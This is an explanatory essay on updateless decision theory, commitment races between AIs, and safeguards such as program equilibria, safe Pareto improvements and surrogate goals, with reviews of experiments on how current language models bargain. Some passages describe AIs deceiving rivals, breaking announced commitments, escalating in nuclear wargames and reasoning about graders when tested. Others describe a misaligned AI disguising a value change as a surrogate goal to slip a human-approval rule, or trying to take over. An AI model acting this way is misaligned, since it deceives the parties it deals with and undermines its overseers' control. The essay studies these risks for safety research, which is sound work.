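Demski uses the term more broadly. A wiki entry on open-minded updatelessness that he edited in May 2026 describes it as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In his 2024 essay, he considers an agent that updates late. It always acts on a prior updated on everything it knew up to some earlier moment, and that moment keeps moving forward. With a delay of one year, the agent would pay Omega every week for a year and then stop, because its prior would then include the result of the toss.

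Demski offers late updating mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't necessarily endorse it. A patient rival could exploit it by making a commitment and waiting. An AI that updates with a one-year delay would resist the commitment at first, but after a year the commitment would be part of its prior, and even an updateless agent yields to a commitment that its prior includes.

Demski has a better argument for letting an AI change its prior. Suppose designers have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates, and an AI that acted on an even mixture of them would cause a catastrophe. If the AI can find out which candidate is right, the designers will want it to find out and use that one. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they would endorse. A co-author of the 2023 proposal commented on his essay that the original idea also allowed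 for revising a prior through philosophical reflection.

Demski considers the objection that an AI that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself to be more updateless. In 2024 he answered that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents keep their properties over time. Demski also answered that an agent with a broad prior starts out so ignorant that it would probably rewrite itself foolishly.

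*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives a definite proposal. In its example, an AI knows that people value either puppies or rainbows, thinks the two equally likely, and will find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 95 on average, so an updateless AI adopts that policy.

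Now suppose people also care about what happens in the world that turns out not to be real. If they value rainbows, they want rainbows in the puppy world too, and vice versa. Always making rainbows then has a 50% chance of being worth 200. That averages 100, while making whatever people value still averages only 95. An updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

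Demski would fix this by having the AI treat the two possibilities like parties in a negotiation. Its fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do. It departs from this only for a policy that is better under both possibilities, and among such policies it picks the one that maximises the product of the gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. In the puppy case, no policy is better under both possibilities, so the AI keeps to the fallback and gives people what they want.

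One reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, because people who care equally about both worlds should want whichever product takes fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is true if an even mixture of puppies and rainbows best describes what people value, but not if they really value one of the two and nobody yet knows which.

Demski acknowledges that the method can't recommend anything better than the fallback if the AI considers two possibilities that are exact opposites, because any gain under one is a loss under the other. A very broad prior could contain an opposite for every possibility. An AI with such a prior might behave like an updateful agent and yield to any rival that had committed.

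### Leaving the question to philosophical reasoning

Wei Dai responded to these difficulties by mostly leaving decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, as he says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He lists logical updatelessness among the problems he left behind, most of which are still wide open, and is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In the comments, he says that when a philosophical problem looks close to solved, new problems tend to appear and show that a solution is still far off.

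If Dai is right, designers who build today's best answer into an AI will probably build in a mistake. They could instead build an AI that works on these questions the way philosophers do and revises its answers, including its answer about which information it should update on. The designers then wouldn't have to choose a final decision theory now, but they would need some way to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. People don't understand their own philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as a procedure.

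The AI would also need an interim rule to follow while it worked through the philosophy, which can take a very long time. If the rule lets every new conclusion change the AI's plans, rivals can make commitments while it thinks and wait for it to find out about them, but if the rule is too rigid, the AI can't use what it learns. Kokotajlo's advice to put off thinking in detail about hostile agents would help with the first problem. But an AI can hardly study bargaining without thinking about incentives, and Soto thinks the AI can learn something about what its rivals will do even from that.

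## Agreements and safeguards that limit the damage when commitments clash

An AI can still meet a rival whose commitment clashes with its own, whatever its designers allow to change its plan. Some researchers accept that some clashes will happen and look for ways to make them less destructive. Many of their proposals rely on a program's ability to read another program and bind itself to a particular response, which is an ability that also makes commitment races dangerous.

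### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player writes a program that chooses her action. The players submit their programs at the same time, and each program can read the others before choosing.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A player who chooses her action directly does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the program game, she can submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 5. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a stable set of programs a program equilibrium.

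Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that conditions like this can stabilise a wide range of results. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates his folk theorem. With some restrictions to ensure that the programs finish running, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if the players could get those payoffs on average by independently choosing strategies, which may be random. It is individually rational if each player gets at least her minimax payoff, the least the others can hold her to if she makes the best reply to what they do.

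In Chicken, a driver's minimax payoff is 1, because the best she can do against a rival who goes straight is swerve. In equilibrium, therefore, both drivers can swerve, for 3 each, or either can go straight while the other swerves, for 4 and 1. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the drivers will reach. If each submits a program that goes straight against the expected program and punishes any other program by going straight too, they can crash.

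Players can miscoordinate like this even if each does the best she can given her beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both owners get nothing. Each owner thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, which picks its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always picks a different one. So each owner submits a program that always picks their own favourite slot, and they don't meet.

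CliqueBot is also fragile, because two versions that differ by a single space defect against each other. A more robust program could cooperate whenever it can prove that its opponent will, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Cooper and colleagues instead study programs that simulate their opponents. One of these, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019, cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent does in the simulation.

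This also keeps two programs from simulating each other forever. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each simulation has a 10% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about ten programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it. A player who always defects against this program gets 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, much less than the 5 she could have had. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation can't reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem.

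### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

If the two sides can't agree on an outcome, they might still agree on a less harmful way to disagree. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes safe Pareto improvements as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, and it is "safe" if this holds however the bargaining would have gone. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale.

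Suppose two AIs are again dividing 100 hours on a supercomputer. Each has locked itself into demanding 60 hours because it could not yet see that the other was doing the same. Without an agreement, they sabotage each other's remaining machines, and each ends up with the equivalent of −50 hours. Under the agreement, they make the same demands but leave the computer idle if the demands clash.

| Demands | Result without the agreement | Result with the agreement |
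|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 60 | −50 and −50 | 0 and 0 |

Neither AI does worse in any row, so neither has to estimate how likely a clash is. They also don't have to agree on what a fair division would be, which was the problem with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who send delegates to negotiate and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. The owners of the two AIs could forbid sabotage but tell their AIs to treat an idle computer as if it were worth −50. The AIs then face a game with the same structure as before, so the owners can expect them to make the same demands, but every negotiation that would have ended in sabotage now ends with an idle computer.

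A milder replacement for conflict can prevent more of the damage. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who would by default go to war over a territory, but instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as war would have. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would suffer losses of 50 in a war, and the stronger side would win 60% of the time. War is then worth 10 on average to the stronger side and −10 to the weaker, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40.

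Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for these agreements. Even if an agreement is better than the way the agents would have bargained by default, an agent might prefer some other way of bargaining to the agreement.

### Surrogate goals

Even without a joint agreement, an AI may be able to limit the damage from threats by adopting a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that its designers don't otherwise care about, meant to attract threats that would have targeted something valuable.

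Suppose a misaligned AI might threaten to wipe a hospital's records, and the hospital's own AI would give in 30% of the time. The designers of the hospital's AI make it also care about a worthless file of random digits, so that it gives in to threats against the file slightly more than 30% of the time. If both threats are equally hard to carry out, the misaligned AI does slightly better by threatening the file. When the hospital's AI refuses, which it does almost 70% of the time, the hospital loses the worthless file instead of its records.

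According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can work without broad changes to the AI's values, as long as the AI is as likely to concede to a threat against the file as to an equally credible threat against the records. But the AI has to make real concessions to protect a worthless file, and if the rival suspects that it won't, the rival will go back to threatening the records.

### Whether each side would accept the terms

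An agreement that would make both sides better off if their demands stayed the same may still tempt one of them to demand more. Suppose one of the AIs on the supercomputer can safely ask for 50 hours, or ask for 90 with a 60% chance that the other AI gives way. If a clash leads to sabotage, which is as bad as losing 50 hours, asking for 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 50 = 34 hours, so the AI asks for 50. If the two agree that a clash will only leave the computer idle, asking for 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 hours, so the AI asks for 90. The other AI then gets 10 hours or nothing instead of 50, and if it foresees this, it will refuse the agreement.

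DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when rational players would accept such terms anyway, in a result they first released in 2024. They use "renegotiation programs", each of which contains a default program that says how it would have bargained without the agreement. When two renegotiation programs meet:

1. Each checks that the other is also willing to renegotiate. If it isn't, the program plays its default.
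2. Each works out what would happen if both defaults played.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each names an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If they name the same one, they carry it out. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

The outcome that renegotiation puts in place of the original threat can still be grim. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep the same demands but replace the doomsday device with an outcome in which each AI tries to take over.

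DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will always want to use some renegotiation program. The main assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. Each player must be certain that a rival that doesn't end up renegotiating with her will treat her renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated her default program. That seems reasonable, since her renegotiation program treats such a rival exactly as her default program would.

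The players might still want different replacements, which would put them back in a bargaining problem. To avoid this, each program can accept a set of outcomes, and the programs pick an efficient one that both accept. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The paper's second main result is that each player is willing to accept replacements at least down to a point called the Pareto meet minimum, where every player gets the lowest payoff she could have in any efficient outcome.

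| Game | Payoffs if commitments clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0 each | 1 each |
| Chicken | −10 each | 1 each |
| Supercomputer | −50 each | 0 each |

In each of these games, the guaranteed minimum is what a player would get by giving in to the other's biggest demand. A player can offer her rival this much without rewarding stubbornness, because the rival could have had it by giving in. If she offered more, the rival might gain by refusing to give in. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because players with some beliefs will offer no more than the minimum. So the result rules out the worst fights, but the supercomputer may still sit idle.

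The proof assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time, without influencing each other, so it leaves out the race to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but says this still needs checking. The players must also be able to verify how each other's programs *would have* responded to different programs, which is much harder for a neural network than for a few lines of code.

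The assumption about punishment may fail too. Instead of studying an AI's program in detail, a rival might just check whether the AI accepts agreements of this kind, and bargain harder if it does. Lukas Finnveden also found that one of the paper's programs offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by pressing for more. Offering the fallback only if the rival doesn't press for more looks like a simple fix, but as of April 2026 nobody had formally confirmed that it works.

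### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to do first

In an agenda published on 20 April 2026, DiGiovanni starts from the view that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. DiGiovanni worries that an early AI, or a person overseeing one, might accidentally make this impossible before anyone has thought it through.

A sensible-looking safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If developers forbade their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt one. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human. A misaligned AI might try to pass off some other change of values as a surrogate goal, but the Center expects an exception this narrow to add little risk.

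Designers could also lose this option if they wait until the theory is finished, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If the AI sets its demands first, it knows that later threats will fall on something worthless, so it has a reason to demand too much. An AI that already has the surrogate goal cares about the file of digits when it decides what to demand.

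The agenda proposes three kinds of work. Researchers would test whether current AI models recommend irrevocable commitments without looking for safer ones, or reject safe Pareto improvements because of simple reasoning mistakes. They would also study what might rule these agreements out, then use the results to write a checklist of risks and a case for AI companies to keep such agreements possible where doing so takes little effort. Finally, they would prepare to hand some of the open questions to AI assistants, which at the time were mostly poor at this kind of reasoning.

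The obstacles it names involve a fear of losing bargaining power. An AI may expect rivals to demand more if it is willing to accept a milder clash, whether or not those rivals accept the agreement themselves. Even if nobody demands more, the AIs may insist on different agreements. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, adds that an AI might refuse an agreement to look aggressive.

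Researchers disagree about what would reassure a rival. One condition, participation independence, requires an AI to demand the same amount whether or not its rival joins the agreement. A stricter one, foreknowledge independence, requires the AI to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the rival wouldn't join. The greedy AI on the supercomputer can meet the first condition by demanding 90 hours from everybody, but it fails the second because it would have demanded only 50 if it hadn't expected a milder clash.

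The agenda also warns that its own measures could backfire, for example by making AIs delay commitments that would have helped. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the total number of people working on any of this at about two and a half full-time workers.

### A period for taking commitments back

Two AIs that both lock in 60 hours would often like to undo it as soon as they see that their commitments clash. One proposal would give them time to do so. Everyone would register commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment would stay revocable for a fixed period. Before the period ended, the party would submit its final decision in a form that nobody could read yet but anyone could check later. The decision could depend on another party's decision only if the other party's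 period ended first.

Here is a round of Chicken in which the period lasts one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice registers a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't yet seen Alice's, registers the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob seals his decision: if Alice keeps her commitment, he revokes his |
| 0:55 | Alice seals her decision to keep hers |
| 1:01 | Alice's period ends |
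| 1:02 | Bob's period ends |
| 1:07 | With both decisions revealed, Alice is bound to go straight and Bob is free to swerve |

Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1, whereas each would have lost 10 if both had thrown out real steering wheels. Bob could have sealed a decision to go straight whatever Alice did, hoping to frighten her. But the decision couldn't have frightened her in time, because anyone who discovers a sealed decision early can cancel it.

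Another rule lets the parties improve on a hasty result. Alice may make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he allows it. For example, Bob could offer to pay her 1.5 if both swerve. She would then get 4.5 and he would get 1.5, so both would do better than if she went straight.

A critic objected that Bob could always have chosen to swerve, so the waiting period changes nothing unless it changes who commits first. If it does, whoever would have been first will prefer an ordinary commitment that nobody can revoke. A defender replied that Alice keeps her advantage because her waiting period ends before Bob's, while Bob gains a way out of a commitment he made only because he heard about hers late.

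The reply works for that kind of accident, but it doesn't stop the race to commit first. Alice wins because she registered one second earlier, so both of them still have a reason to register before thinking. The proposal allows this race at the very beginning and aims to prevent any afterwards. Parties can also race outside the system. A party that can bind itself by rewriting its own code doesn't need to register anything, and someone might get around the sealing rule by announcing a decision and paying a trusted third party to seal it. The rules also order commitments by clock time, so they don't cover logical precommitments, which others discover by analysing an agent.

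### Agents that haggle

Vanessa Kosoy's haggling agents find a deal by trial and error over many rounds, without needing a shared system. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that expands a draft by Kosoy, describes the procedure. Each agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It picks one of those under which it would do best, acts on it until something happens that the hypothesis rules out, and then picks again from those that remain. In infra-Bayesian learning theory, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world, and the agent prepares for the worst about the rest.

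In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents start with the hopeful hypothesis that the other will always cooperate, which would make defecting worth 6. Both therefore defect, which disproves both hypotheses. They then move to less hopeful ones, in which the other cooperates only if the agent itself sometimes does. If they lower their hopes at about the same rate, they should end up cooperating and getting 5 each. If one lowers its hopes slightly more slowly, it should get a little more than the other.

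They also have to reach the deal at the same time. The post supposes that many of the hypotheses contain a "password", a sequence of moves after which the other agent will supposedly settle into a pattern. With enough passwords of different lengths, two agents should eventually finish theirs at the same time. Most of this is conjecture. The researcher whose work the post is based on called the argument "pretty informal" in a review.

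Kosoy's comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describe how haggling can fail. If two agents lower their demands at very different rates, one may give up on any deal and play it safe while the other still hopes for more. In the prisoner's dilemma, both then defect and get a payoff of 1. With three or more players, the result can be wasteful even if the agents are identical.

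The post illustrates the difficulty with a game in which three players each name a partner. If two name each other, they get 3 each and the third gets nothing. If nobody pairs up, all three get 2.5. The agents start by trying for 3, so two of them eventually pair up and lock in their reward. An agent equally likely to be any of the three expects only 2, less than the 2.5 it would get if they all avoided pairing.

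Haggling also works only if the agents can recover from their mistakes. The post assumes that an agent can always get back to where it started, which fails if an opponent never forgives a defection. In Chicken, two haggling agents would each start by expecting the other to swerve, so they would crash. They might learn from this mistake if it only dented a car, but not if it led to a nuclear launch. The review expresses hope of extending the idea to single encounters between programs that can read each other, but nobody has done so yet.

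### Rivals that never agreed

A misaligned AI may have no interest in a shared system or a less damaging clash, so designers also need to know what their AI can do alone. Their AI could add an exception to its commitment, like the one a reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed for unfamiliar standards of fairness.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a broader exception, in which an AI demands 60% unless it verifies that its rival has already made an incompatible commitment. Suppose the AI then takes whatever the rival's demand leaves. In the supercomputer example, it gets 40 hours instead of −50 if its rival committed blindly to 60. But a rival that reads the exception first can commit to 90, leaving the AI with 10. If the AI's demand for 60 had no exception, the same rival would have settled for 40. According to the agenda, an AI that expects this may keep its commitment unconditional.

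Let *r* be the share of rivals that read the AI's program before committing. The rest blindly demand 60. The exception is worth 10*r* + 40(1 − *r*) and an unconditional demand is worth 60*r* − 50(1 − *r*), so the AI drops the exception once *r* is above about 64%. If the blind rivals have all agreed to leave the computer idle after a clash, the threshold falls to 44%. Making clashes less damaging therefore gives the AI more reason to commit unconditionally.

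The table shows what each safeguard does against a rival that never agreed to it.

| Safeguard | Result against a rival that never agreed |
|---|---|
| Program that cooperates only with its match | The AI punishes the rival as a stranger, and in Chicken they may crash |
| Renegotiation program | The AI plays its default, so a clash is as bad as before |
| Period for taking commitments back | No protection, because the rival binds itself elsewhere |
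| Haggling | The AI eventually gets about what it could secure alone, if it can survive its early mistakes |
| Exception for earlier commitments | The AI avoids a crash by giving in |
| Surrogate goal | Threats fall on something worthless, if the rival believes the AI cares about it |

Of these, only the surrogate goal can spare the hospital's records without making its AI give in noticeably more often. The rival doesn't have to promise anything, because it prefers to threaten the new target. A surrogate goal can't deflect what Parfit calls a warning, where the rival would lose nothing by wiping the records and so has no reason to target a file of random digits instead. It may also be useless against a rival that committed to threatening the records before the hospital's AI had a surrogate goal.

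A renegotiation program does no harm against an outsider, as long as the AI hasn't raised its demands because it expects a milder clash. The greedy AI on the supercomputer has raised its demand to 90 hours. That demand is worth 54 if every rival has agreed to leave the computer idle when demands clash, but 54 − 20*z* if a share *z* of them will resort to sabotage. If *z* is above 20%, the AI would have done better to ask for 50 hours.

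## Testing how current AI models handle predictors and commitments

Whichever safeguard or decision theory designers choose, they need to know how their AI actually decides. Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train these models on text and don't write a decision rule for them, so they have to test a model to learn how it treats predictors and commitments.

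A designer would want to know what a model chooses in Newcomb-like problems, whether its choices fit the decision theory it claims to hold, and, for commitment races, how readily it commits itself and whether it yields to a rival that has already committed. A tester could measure rashness fairly easily by telling the model what share of rivals have already committed, then varying that figure to see where the model stops committing. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −10, committing without knowing what the rival has done is better than waiting only if the share is below one in 12. If the model still commits when the share is 30%, its expected payoff is −0.2, compared with 2.4 from waiting.

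### Knowing a theory and favouring it

Tests of Newcomb-like choices start from a dataset of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. Its capability questions have a correct answer, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, and its attitude questions ask which choice or argument the model favours. Without the capability questions, a tester couldn't tell a model that prefers CDT from one that has misunderstood the problem.

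Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models leaned towards EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 that year.

This is little evidence of how models would choose in Bomb or against committed rivals, where EDT and CDT agents choose alike. FDT also agrees with EDT on nearly all the questions, so a trend towards FDT would look much like a trend towards EDT. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that stronger models are moving towards some other theory that the dataset measures badly. Opus 4.7 reportedly says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

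Emery Cooper, commenting on the post with other members of the dataset's team, reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT, FDT and an updateless version of EDT all give the same answer, so the model didn't fully agree with any of the three. Updateless theories differ from ordinary EDT on only two of the questions. These results hardly suggest a hidden preference for FDT, although two questions are too few to rule one out.

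Cooper set aside another 16 questions because the answers could depend on something other than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The dataset counts that as a CDT answer, but it might only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

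In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the team said it tentatively planned to measure updatelessness separately, which would mostly mean adding questions on which EDT and UDT disagree. The dataset has only a few of these, including versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging.

### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and ran ten games at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time.

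Six models always defected at a similarity of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a similarity of 80%, then went back to never cooperating at higher scores. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random.

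A model that takes the score as the chance that both players act alike still has to guess what the other player does when it doesn't match. With the payoffs used earlier (5 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 6 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), cooperating is better above a score of 20% if a non-matching player always defects, and above 60% if it does the opposite of what the model does. Kundu and colleagues found models making both assumptions, the first far more often.

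Models that reason like this might avoid racing against copies of themselves, but a rival could exploit this reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A misaligned AI that could forge a high score might therefore get such a model to cooperate and then defect against it.

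### Models that read each other's programs

A commitment fixed in an AI's program helps only if rivals can read the program correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

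In Chicken, reading programs correctly 88% of the time would not be enough to make commitment worthwhile. Suppose an AI commits to going straight, and its rival swerves if it reads the AI's program correctly but goes straight if it misreads it. Committing then beats the payoff of 3 that each gets when both swerve only if the rival reads correctly more than 13 times in 14, or about 93% of the time. A program that always goes straight is much easier to read than most of the 239 programs, which gives crude agents another advantage.

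Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of a Chinese model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against one another. In each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

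The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage, and later programs mostly reacted to how the opponent had played. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, the plain score-maximisers took over the population in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the population could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive one.

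Neither game is much like a commitment race, since a player who always defects gives the other no reason to yield. The games in Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, are not much like one either. Two agents running on o4-mini took turns reading each other's code and rewriting their own as the best reply, with feedback from test games. In three simple games where both players always get the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best joint result. In the hardest of these, each player gets 11 if they match on the best action, but a mismatch can lose each of them 30. The agents did less well at gathering food together on a grid, where their results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

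Lin and colleagues' method would be dangerous in Chicken, because an agent that always writes the best reply to its rival's code would swerve for any program that always goes straight.

### Threats, promises and refusals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

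Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included alerts and posturing as well as strikes. The successes came mostly from players that had already shown they would follow through.

These models look like agents that refuse to yield, but the announcements weren't binding, so no model faced a rival that couldn't back down. The setting may also have encouraged stubbornness, because the models were playing national leaders, one of them described as risk-tolerant, and every game ended with a winner.

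Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most between games with and without a deadline. It lost all four of its games without a deadline, because opponents learned that it would hold back and escalated against it. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening a strategic strike. A designer who had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it gives way under pressure. All three models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

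The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time, but only 50% for Gemini. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that honesty also depends on the game. They had three frontier models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan.

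Some of the models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, which led to unequal payoffs throughout. In a commitment race, a similar misunderstanding could cause a crash if one model announced a real commitment and the other took it for a bluff.

A closer test of yielding would tell the model that its rival is bound by a commitment. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes prompts in which the other party has signed a legal agreement to take an action, with heavy penalties for breaking it. A tester can compare the model's choice in these prompts with its choice when the other party has only stated its intent. But a designer would also need to know whether the model's choice depends on why the rival signed, since a policy of resisting can deter only a rival that considers it before signing.

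There is less evidence on unfair offers. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), most of the models said they would reject ultimatum offers below roughly $20, while Meta AI would accept $1. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that when models made the offers, only one model in 12 matched the human average offer of 40% of the total.

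In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to change how a model responds to threats. Their surrogate goal was to prevent other agents from burning their own money. The model had to react to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to spend that money on hurting its owner. The method that worked best was scaffolding, which is extra software that controls what the model sees and does. Further training came second, and instructing the model came last. A designer who wants a surrogate goal therefore probably shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

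### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in wording can change a model's choice. Some of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated much less when the instructions described how different the players were rather than how similar. A model that follows a decision theory should recognise the same problem in both descriptions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes frontier models as fairly coherent, but notes that their stated beliefs and implied preferences can still differ from what they do.

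Models also differ, so a result for one is weak evidence about the rest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 25 models, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its prisoner's dilemma choices and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%.

A model tested on a famous puzzle may also repeat an answer from its training data, which probably includes years of argument about Newcomb's problem and Bomb. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner scrambled the names in their programs to reduce this problem, but they still say that game-strategy texts in the training data may have influenced the programs their agents wrote. Testers could disguise Bomb in a similar way, though a capable model may recognise its structure anyway.

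A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its answers will be graded, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour. The effect could be larger in Bomb, because a model that writes "Left" doesn't actually burn. It may be giving the answer it thinks a grader wants, or the one that sounds most principled.

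### A test for Left-takers and resisters

A model could resist committed rivals because it follows the policy that looked best in advance, which would also lead it to take Left in Bomb. Or it could have learned a simple rule against giving in to bullies, which doesn't apply to Bomb. These two models would behave alike against many rivals but very differently against an unresponsive one. One experiment with four versions could distinguish them.

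A test could give an agent 100 credits of computing time for a long job and score it on how much it finishes. The main server normally uses no credits, and a backup uses 10. If the main server has a visible fault, using it takes 60 credits. A second model, which has studied the agent's past work, predicts what the agent would do if it saw a fault, and plants one only if it predicts that the agent would switch to the backup. The second model doesn't run a copy of the agent, so the agent has no reason to think that it is itself a simulation.

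Suppose the forecasts are right 95% of the time. A policy of using the server even when it is faulty loses an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 credits, while a policy of switching when it is faulty loses 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 credits. This is the Bomb problem with smaller stakes. In the second version, the server is faulty regardless of the forecast.

The other two versions replace the fault with a rival that demands 10 credits and destroys 60 if the agent refuses. In one, the rival makes the demand only if it predicts that the agent will pay, again with 95% accuracy. In the other, it makes the same demand of every agent. The instructions describe all this accurately before the job starts, so an updateless agent can take it into account when choosing its policy.

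| Version | Left-taker | Agent with a rule against giving in | Updateful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault depends on the forecast | Uses the faulty server | Switches | Switches |
| Fault is there regardless | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Demand depends on the forecast | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
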